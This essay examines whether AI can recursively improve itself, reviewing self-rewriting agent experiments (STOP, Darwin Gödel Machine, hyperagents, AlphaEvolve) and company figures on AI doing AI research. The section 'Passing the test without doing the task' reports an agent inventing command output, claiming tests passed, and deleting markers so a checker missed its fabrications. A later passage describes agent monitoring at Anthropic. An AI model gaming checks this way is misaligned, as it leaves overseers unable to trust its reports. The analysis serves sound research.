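Hanson still holds his earlier view of how technology advances. Responding to the alarm over ChatGPT in *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) argued that very large single advances, technologies that improve a broad range of abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare, so a technology with all three features would be rarer still. Language models do improve a broad range of abilities, but they don't clearly have the other two features, since several companies have built similar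 systems by similar methods. In 2008 he had already listed information leaks and shared standards among the things that stop one competitor from pulling far ahead.

Deep learning partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. A huge community wrote the training text, which contains the many small insights that Hanson thought a useful system needs. But a general learning method absorbed those insights without anyone entering them by hand, which is closer to what Yudkowsky said in 2008 than to Hanson's defence of Cyc.

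### Whether a trained network can rewrite itself

The receipt program could find and fix its own fault because its rule for filing pharmacy bills was in a file. In a trained network, the same rule might be spread over millions of weights that are also used for other tasks. Lenat designed Eurisko's units as separate parts and wrote down what they were for, but nobody has done this for the network's weights.

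A trained network could still improve itself by rewriting code, because it has source code in the form of the program that sets its structure, chooses its training examples, measures its error and adjusts its weights. The weights are more like the machine instructions that a compiler produces, which programmers rarely edit directly. The training program is far shorter than the list of weights, people wrote it in a readable language, and a language model may have been trained on thousands of pages about similar programs. This is nearly what Yudkowsky wanted for Elisson, although the program and those pages explain how the mind was trained, not how it thinks.

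A network can also help with its own development without directly editing its weights. It can write better instructions for itself, improve its scaffold, or produce and select examples for further training. It can also suggest a design change, such as 80% more units in each layer, which somebody can test by building and training that version. Some people expect AI to learn to predict the effects of changing particular weights, much as it has learned to predict the shapes of proteins. This is possible, but the predictions would have to be very good to improve the network more than training it on more examples would, since training already calculates which way to adjust every weight.

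Today's AI systems learned to program without the "codic cortex", a special sense for code, that Yudkowsky proposed. They learned largely from code that people had written, and they use much the same tools as human programmers. This made the ability much cheaper to produce than he had supposed. It also gives less reason to expect a program to be brilliant at redesigning itself while still poor at everything else.

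The main obstacle is that changing the training program does not change the existing weights. The change helps only after someone trains a new network, or at least trains the old one further. In a conventional program, a better filing rule works as soon as the program restarts. Training a new network may take months, and the new network may differ from the old one in unintended ways, so people have to test even abilities that the change was not meant to affect.

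Small experiments reduce the expense but don't remove it. If a full run costs $800 million and a useful test costs 1% of that, a program that tries a hundred ideas spends another $800 million before it has improved at all. It may save a great deal of human labour, provided that it chooses the ideas, runs the tests and judges the results itself.

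## What programs that rewrite their own code have achieved

Changing a language model's scaffold, the code around the model, is much cheaper than changing its weights, because the new version can be tested without any training. The experiments closest to a seed AI have therefore kept the model's weights fixed and let the model rewrite its scaffold. They bear mainly on premises 3 and 4, which concern whether a fairly simple program can begin to improve itself and whether its improvements help it make more.

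### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program they called the seed improver. It takes a program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The team gave the seed improver its own code to improve, then had each new version improve itself. They scored each version by how well it improved programs for another task.

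In the main task, a program has to predict the labels of new strings of ten binary digits from labeled examples, some of which are wrong. A hidden rule sets the correct label by whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones. With GPT-4 as the language model, average results rose over the first three rounds. One of the improved versions also beat the seed improver on five tasks that were not used in its development. On a logic puzzle the score rose from 21% to 75%, but on a problem of assigning facilities to locations it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

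GPT-4 mostly proposed well-known search methods, such as keeping several of the best attempts and building on each. A few of its scaffolds resembled ones published after its training data ended, so it can't have copied those. Even so, Zelikman and colleagues didn't think its scaffolds were better than the ones experts write by hand.

Repeated self-improvement made the results worse with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced an improvement of at least 3%. Its ideas were usually reasonable, but the code it wrote for them was too simple or wrong.

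This is good evidence that self-improvement of this kind needs a minimum level of ability, since the seed improver was the same each time and only the language model differed. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was above the starting threshold, because reaching that threshold also requires the program to save human work. The seed improver is short enough to write in an afternoon, but it is useless without a language model as capable as GPT-4, so S, the labour of writing the seed, has to include the labour of building the model.

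### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system improves a coding agent, a language model with a scaffold that lets it run commands and edit files by itself. The first agent was deliberately crude, with one tool for running commands and another that could only view or overwrite whole files.

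The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, then more if it does well enough.
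5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent is random but weighted. The weight is

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves 20% of the tasks. So the system mostly builds on good agents but keeps returning to ones with few children.

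Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, sets of tasks that a computer can mark. SWE-bench Verified contains real faults in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains mostly single-file tasks in several programming languages. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench, did not change during the run.

On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first one. On a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The gain was smaller on the full Polyglot benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%, probably in part because the system had picked the agent for its score on the sample.

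The agents had given themselves tools to view a few lines of a file and to replace an exact piece of text, which is much less error-prone than rewriting the whole file. They had also started to try a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have missed that agent.

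### How much came from self-modification

The team also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent so far becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so each agent builds on the latest one | 23.0% | 14.0% |

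In the third version, the agents got better at programming but never did the rewriting. This version gained 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench, and letting improved agents do the rewriting added the other 11. The archive mattered more, since there was almost no progress without it.

These figures allow a very crude estimate of the ratio between successive gains, which premise 4 depends on. Self-modification raised the total gain on SWE-bench from 19 points to 30, a factor of about 1.6. In Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's pile, a k of 0.37 multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by the same factor. The Polyglot figures give a k of about 0.42. Percentage points are a poor unit for this, and a longer run might give a higher ratio, because the version with a fixed rewriter had levelled off early. But on this evidence, improvements help produce further improvements,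 though not nearly enough to sustain the process.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing probably accounted for most of that, since testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 and roughly half of the 80 new agents got past the first test. At $190,000 per person-year, $22,000 pays for six weeks of a programmer's time. The system produced an agent about as good as the best open-source one checked by the SWE-bench organisers, but not as good as the best closed ones. On Polyglot it did far better than Aider, an open-source agent that people had been developing and testing on that benchmark for over a year.

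This saved labour on a small, well-defined job. The size of the saving is hard to estimate, because Aider's developers were making a tool for working programmers, not just trying to raise a score. The $22,000 also excludes the cost of designing the search, writing the benchmark tasks and training the language model.

### A better scaffold or a better model

People can also improve an agent by putting a newer language model into the old scaffold. Zhang and colleagues tested both the first agent and the best one with several models.

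| Benchmark | Language model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Whether self-modification raised scores more than changing the model did depended on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, self-modification raised the score by 30 points, while putting the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the first agent did not raise it. On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score by about 18 points, slightly more than self-modification did. With the stronger model in place, the improved scaffold added only about one point.

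The most likely explanation is that the first agent's crude editing tool was a severe handicap in large projects with many files, and no model could make up for it. Most Polyglot tasks involve writing one file from scratch, so the tool mattered less there. Improvements to the scaffold and the model can also reinforce each other. On SWE-bench, the newer model didn't improve the score in the old scaffold but raised it by 9.5 points in the new one.

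Zhang and colleagues observe that newer models have allowed simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks. If so, some of the labour that self-modification saves would soon have been unnecessary anyway. They expect other parts of the scaffold, such as external memory, to stay useful because a model can't do those jobs by itself.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A program that rewrites itself to raise a score may do so without getting better at the task. In one early STOP experiment, a change to the format of the answers caused the scoring code to report an accuracy of over 1,000%.

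In a subtler case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a command and its output, then wrote that all the tests had passed. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of fixing this. The scaffold recorded special markers whenever the agent actually used a tool, and a checking program looked for imitations of those markers in the model's text.

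One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers that the checking program looked for, so the model could go on inventing results undetected. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code, so the team hid it from them. More than forty years earlier, one of Eurisko's heuristics had exploited a similar loophole by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

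An accuracy of 1,000% is obviously wrong, but finding the missing markers required someone to read the agent's code. That work is part of V, the labour of supervision, and it grows with the number of changes. In the main experiments, o1 had access to the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements. Cheating probably doesn't explain the main result, though, because the team found no sign in the logs that any agent had stored the answers, and the improvements also helped on tasks from the other benchmark.

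Hiding the test is one way to reduce this work. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a newer system, AIDE², keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation. People still have to write that evaluation and keep it hidden.

### Choosing better parents

Later systems have mostly tried to search more efficiently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and others published in 2025, is based on the idea that the best programmer among the agents may not produce the best descendants. Suppose one agent solves 45% of the tasks and its descendants average 44%, while another solves 40% and its descendants average 52%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour the first agent if both had the same number of children, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second because it scores an agent by how well all its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*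 (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a perfect version of this measure would be enough to imitate the original Gödel machine. In practice the system has to estimate the measure from the few descendants it has tested.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, changed how the system decides what to rewrite. Earlier systems generally based each rewrite on one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also use an agent's work on several tasks at once, or compare its work on one task with that of an agent from another family. Liu and colleagues prove that this speeds up the search, but only in a simplified model where the effects of different changes add up, which leaves out the kind of compounding that premise 4 needs.

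*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* compares the reported scores. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% and the Mendel Gödel Machine solved 78.3%. SICA, a self-improving agent from about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improved from 17% to 53% on a different sample.

The systems used different language models, and the model alone can change a score by about 20 points, so these scores don't establish a trend in self-improvement. The final scores of the two later machines also mean little here without the scores of the agents they started from. With only 60 tasks, each is worth 1.7 points.

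### Rewriting the procedure for improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the instructions o1 follows when it looks for improvements. People wrote those instructions for coding agents, on the assumption that an agent that programs better is also better at improving itself. That assumption is reasonable for programming, but an agent that gets better at judging research papers doesn't necessarily get better at rewriting its own code.

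In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction. Each of their agents has one part that does the task and another that can rewrite both parts. The earlier Gödel Agent could also edit its own procedure for making changes, but the hyperagent experiments are more informative because they include controls and five runs of each version.

On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although they weren't designed for programming. The team then tested them on two other tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, which are formulas that score a simulated robot's movements so that it can learn.

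| Version | Predicting acceptance | Writing reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed rewriter | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored zero at predicting acceptance because it answered in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from correcting the format. The final score was still higher than the 0.630 scored by an agent that people had designed for the task.

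The comparison between the third and last rows is unusually relevant to the seed AI argument because it compares self-modification with hand programming on the same job. People adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to each task by rewriting its instructions. The hyperagents scored higher without that help, but the difference was not statistically significant. The hyperagents therefore saved some human work, though nobody recorded how long people had spent on the adaptation, and it may have been only a few days.

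Another experiment tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general. The team took hyperagents developed on the first two tasks, froze the part that makes changes, and used it to develop agents that mark solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original version of that part produced a median gain of zero over 50 rounds, while the developed versions produced large gains. The developed versions included methods that were useful across tasks, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking which changes had worked.

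This is the best experimental evidence so far for recursive self-improvement in the sense used here, because the programs got better at making improvements and this ability carried over to a new subject. But the ability started from a very low level. The first marking agent also scored zero because of the format of its answers, so a rewriter that had learned to check the format would already have had a large advantage. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish improvement that is unlimited or speeds itself up.

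### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has had more practical effect than any of the systems above, though it doesn't rewrite its own scaffold. The user supplies a description of a problem, a first program, and a program to score the solutions. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, uses Gemini models to alter the better ones, then runs and scores the results.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The system also sped up a kernel, a short routine that does heavy arithmetic on a chip, by 23%, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's programs, so this is a small case of self-improvement.

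The loop is weak. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the routine had been taking up only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. To keep the loop going, AlphaEvolve would need to find savings elsewhere, and training Gemini 1% faster does very little to help it find them.

Even a 1% saving on an $800 million training run would be $8 million, or about 42 person-years at $190,000 each. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve also saved labour directly, by cutting kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, says the company was regularly using it to help design its AI chips. It also says the system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory,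 a job that had previously taken people months.

These are the company's own figures for its successes, and they leave out the work of explaining the problem. Most of the mathematical experiments in the 2025 report took only hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months refining goals and constraints until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. O'Regan asked in 1999 where a program gets its definition of "optimal", and people still have to write it.

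The results also depend on the language model. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve* summarises tests in which the solutions were worse when the system used only small models. They were also worse when it asked for improvements to the first program every time instead of building on earlier improvements.

### What each system could change

| System | What it may change | What stays fixed | What people supplied | Whether gains continued |
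|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The program that asks the model for improvements | Language model, scoring | Seed improver, tasks, scoring | Rose over three rounds with GPT-4; fell with weaker models |
| SICA | Its whole codebase | Language model, tasks | First agent, tasks | Rose from 17% to 53%; nothing shows whether it would have gone further |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and way of working | Language model, choice of parents, instructions for finding improvements | First agent, search method, benchmarks | Rose over 80 rounds; nobody knows about longer runs |
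| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Method of finding improvements | Search method, benchmarks | Reached 56.7%; a single score can't show a trend |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The three ways of proposing changes | Search method, benchmarks | Reached 78.3%; a single score can't show a trend |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its procedure for making changes | Language model, scoring, choice of parents in the main experiments | First agent, tasks, simulator, scoring | Rose over 100 rounds, without evidence of speeding up |
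| AlphaEvolve | The programs it works on, and its prompts | Scoring, the search method | Problem description, first program, scoring | New uses for at least a year; no sign that each made the next easier |

In every case, people supplied tasks that a computer can score. The systems therefore show that self-modification works on tasks whose results are easy to check, which are also the tasks where it saves the most labour.

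Every system also relies on a language model for most of its reasoning, and that model improves only when people release a new one. The experiments therefore give premise 3 some support if the language model already exists, but very little if the project has to pay to develop it.

### Systems that retrain their own weights

None of these systems retrained the language model it was using. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own training program, but they left this out because training takes so much computing power. AlphaEvolve came closest, by speeding up a routine that Google then used to train Gemini.

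Some models train on material they have produced themselves. In STaR, a method Zelikman and colleagues described in 2022, a language model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems. The training program discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer and trains the model on the rest. The model can then solve harder problems. In another method, a model invents programming problems and trains on them. Zhang and colleagues list several more recent systems of this kind.

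These methods save the labour of writing examples but, like AlphaGo Zero, they change the weights and leave the training procedure as people wrote it. The self-rewriting agents change their code and keep the same weights. A full seed AI would have to change both, and then judge whether the new training program had produced a better mind.

The cost of testing is a serious obstacle to this. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 attempts were affordable because they cost $22,000 altogether, and about half of the new agents couldn't even edit code reliably. At the $8 million assumed earlier for a small training test, 80 attempts would cost $640 million. A system that rewrites its own training program therefore can't rely as much on trial and error. It has to be good at predicting which changes are worth testing, which is part of what makes a human researcher valuable.

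## How much of the work of building AI is now done by AI

The self-rewriting agents did not change the weights of their language models. In the large AI companies, agents now also help to produce new weights by writing training code, running experiments and finding faults in the models that will replace them. This is by far the largest trial yet of the idea that AI can save labour by helping to develop itself, though it isn't a seed AI, because people still direct the work.

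Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves, which choose what to measure and publish, and which benefit from looking advanced.

### Lines of code

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that its staff added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure is probably a slight undercount, because other programs automatically generated some of the remaining lines. TechSpot reports a similar rise at Google, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and later 75%.

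The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than the share of labour it saves. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code (an invented figure) and Claude does 80% of that writing. That frees at most 32% of the week, which would make the engineer about one and a half times as productive. Reviewing Claude's code then uses up some of the time saved.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

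There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a report on risk. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

### Work that Claude leads

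In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index rates research and engineering tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

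At AL3, for example, a researcher might ask Claude to write one test, check it herself, and then ask for the next. At AL4, she might ask it to find out why a training run keeps crashing and fix it, and then review only the diagnosis and the repair. At AL5, Claude would notice the problem, decide what to do, and test and install the repair without her.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages.

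The index doesn't count hours, so the same index value is compatible with very different savings. If tasks that Claude leads take people 10% of the time they used to, and everything else takes 50%, human labour falls to about 40% of what it was. With 30% and 80%, it falls only to 67%. In the original formula, *a*, the share of the work that the program does for itself, would be 0.6 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, before counting any extra supervision.

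People still do most of the deciding about what to do next. Anthropic tested how well models could do this, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. An agent with this record would correct many bad decisions but also spoil many good ones, so someone still has to choose between its judgement and a person's.

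Agents do much better once someone has set the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of them to study whether a weaker model could reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored them by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

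Computing for the agents cost about as much as five weeks of a researcher's pay at $190,000 a year, and the two researchers worked for two weeks between them. The agents therefore cost more than twice as much as the researchers but closed four times as much of the gap. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

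### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction and can complete some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

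OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at real requests from researchers, and sorted the requests by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took, and each could have taken thirty seconds or half a day, so we can't work out how much labour the agents saved. The classifier also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may well be the hardest to hand over to agents.

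By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. If a researcher has ten agents try ten versions of an experiment and keeps one, the work of all ten counts towards the total.

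The agents are also expensive. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000 for the median researcher, which is not far below the cost of a person-year, and $1.75 million for the top tenth, which is more than nine times that cost. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do, but an agent that does a researcher's work saves no money if it costs as much as the researcher's wage.

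### More activity than output

Agents can do a lot of work without producing proportionate results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. With a 180% increase, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

Research gives similar reason for caution. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they show how an agent could complete every step of a project and still save the researchers little work.

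In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted performance on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. This is hard to reconcile with the rising success rates in OpenAI's account, unless the two refer to different tasks. Neither directly measures whether the research led to better models.

The best evidence on that question is a METR report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic. METR worked with the company from August to October, examined its data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) gives METR's main finding, that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's own report on a model it released in September, had found no sustained doubling in the pace of development. The two findings differ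 less than they seem to, because METR's central estimate is slightly below a doubling.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of this share. On a simple reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

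This is far less than the gain staff reported in informal polls, where some employees thought the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. Both estimates can be accurate, because individuals can speed up much more than the whole company does. A researcher who finishes a job in an hour may then wait two days for computers to run the experiment, and researchers' efforts can overlap. The fourfold gain in the March poll and METR's near-doubling happen to fit a λ (the exponent for duplicated research effort) of 0.5, though one company's experience can't establish that value.

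METR's estimate has weaknesses too. It relies on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. And Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

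### Why the company may need more people

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned against concluding that AI companies need fewer people if AI does most of each task. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* quotes him as saying that if Claude writes 90% of the code, a company usually needs just as many software engineers.

Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers, who complete 1,000 tasks a year. Agents then do three-quarters of the work on each task, using $5,000 of computing per task. The laboratory can now do the same tasks with fewer people, or attempt many more tasks.

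| | Before agents | Same number of tasks | Six times as many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Human work per task (person-years) | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Total human work (person-years) | 100 | 25 | 150 |
| Wages at $190,000 per person-year | $19 million | $4.75 million | $28.5 million |
| Computing for agents | None | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total cost | $19 million | $9.75 million | $58.5 million |

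In the last column, people do only a quarter of each task, but the laboratory needs 50% more people and spends three times as much. It still uses less labour per task, since 6,000 tasks would once have taken 600 person-years. But this is a saving on the way to human-level AI only if the project needed the extra 5,000 tasks.

Some of the extra work is probably not essential. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that together made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic cites the fixes as work that wouldn't otherwise have been done, so they didn't save anyone four years of work.

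Other extra work is needed because improvements get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that each improvement can take more work than the last even while progress speeds up. If the next improvement takes four times as many tasks as the last, and people do a quarter of each task instead of all of it, it takes as much human labour as before.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies doubled or tripled every year between 2022 and 2025. If Anthropic's staff also doubled in the year to October 2026 while its pace rose 1.9 times, the company used about as many person-years for each step of progress as it had a year before. Its staff may have grown more slowly, and many of them don't do research. But a company can double its pace and hand a quarter of its research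 to AI without reducing the human labour behind each improvement.

Computing adds to the cost. One estimate is that only a tenth of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a public model. At that ratio, a company that spends $800 million on its final runs spends another $7.2 billion on the other work. Agents that make experiments easier to set up give people a reason to run more of them.

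The labour of supervision, V in the original formula, is also rising. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a study of Anthropic's workforce in which setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. By August 2026, agents that took instructions from individual employees worked six times as many hours as the employees did, but spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If the sixfold figure includes the waiting, the agents were active about 1.2 hours for each hour an employee worked.

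Code review has become a bottleneck for the same reason. Anthropic now has another copy of Claude check every proposed change. It estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

Routine monitoring is easier to automate. Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, and a monitoring program checked every action before the agent carried it out. According to Raj, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people saw about 50 of them. So the human work of monitoring for dangerous behaviour hardly grows with the number of agents, though the work of judging their research does seem to grow. These figures don't show how much dangerous behaviour the two systems miss.

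### Whether the process can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more staff or computing power from outside, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. METR's finding doesn't settle this, since Anthropic's computing power grew over the period.

Their test multiplies three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

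1. **The return on research.** This is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. Progress at a steady percentage rate therefore needs twice as much research effort for every doubling of efficiency.
2. **The effect of better models on research effort.** They measure models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The number they need is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point on the index.
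3. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They put this at 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of the software raises the index by about 4.5 points.

If the first number is 1 and the third is 6.5, the second has to be greater than about 0.15, so a model that is one point better has to raise research effort by roughly 15%. Over 4.5 points this compounds to nearly double the research effort, which is about what the next doubling of efficiency requires.

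The estimate of the actual effect uses the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff poll. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Claude Code came out. If research effort quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by about half. Effort would need to double for the process to sustain itself, so progress would gradually slow unless people kept adding staff and computers.

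The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain estimates. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate, and a more recent one that they cite is tenfold. If research effort still triples, the tenfold estimate lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so the 9% implied by a fourfold gain would be enough. But the fourfold gain is very probably too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point, which is below the threshold on either estimate. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold for the same gain in efficiency. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

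They expect the effect of each point to increase, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The companies could settle much of this by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and agents, and how fast their software is improving.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not lead to human-level AI. The paper distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help with improving algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI might get better very quickly at making training code run faster, where success can be timed, and much more slowly at calming an angry customer. AI might also speed up only one part of AI development. Suppose training has two stages that cost $50 million each, and agents can improve only the second. Making that stage a thousand times cheaper would still leave a total of just over $50 million,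 because improving only one stage can't cut the total by more than half.

### One program and thirty thousand agents

In 1998 Yudkowsky imagined a single program that would study its own architecture and rewrite it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a looser idea of recursive improvement, in which AI agents, people, automatic tests and computing centres form one research system. No part has to rewrite itself, as long as each round of improvements makes the system better at producing the next.

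AI development in 2026 fits this description better than it fits a seed AI. Claude writes code that helps to train a successor, but its own weights stay the same. And no one can explain Claude's design to it part by part, as Yudkowsky planned to do for Elisson.

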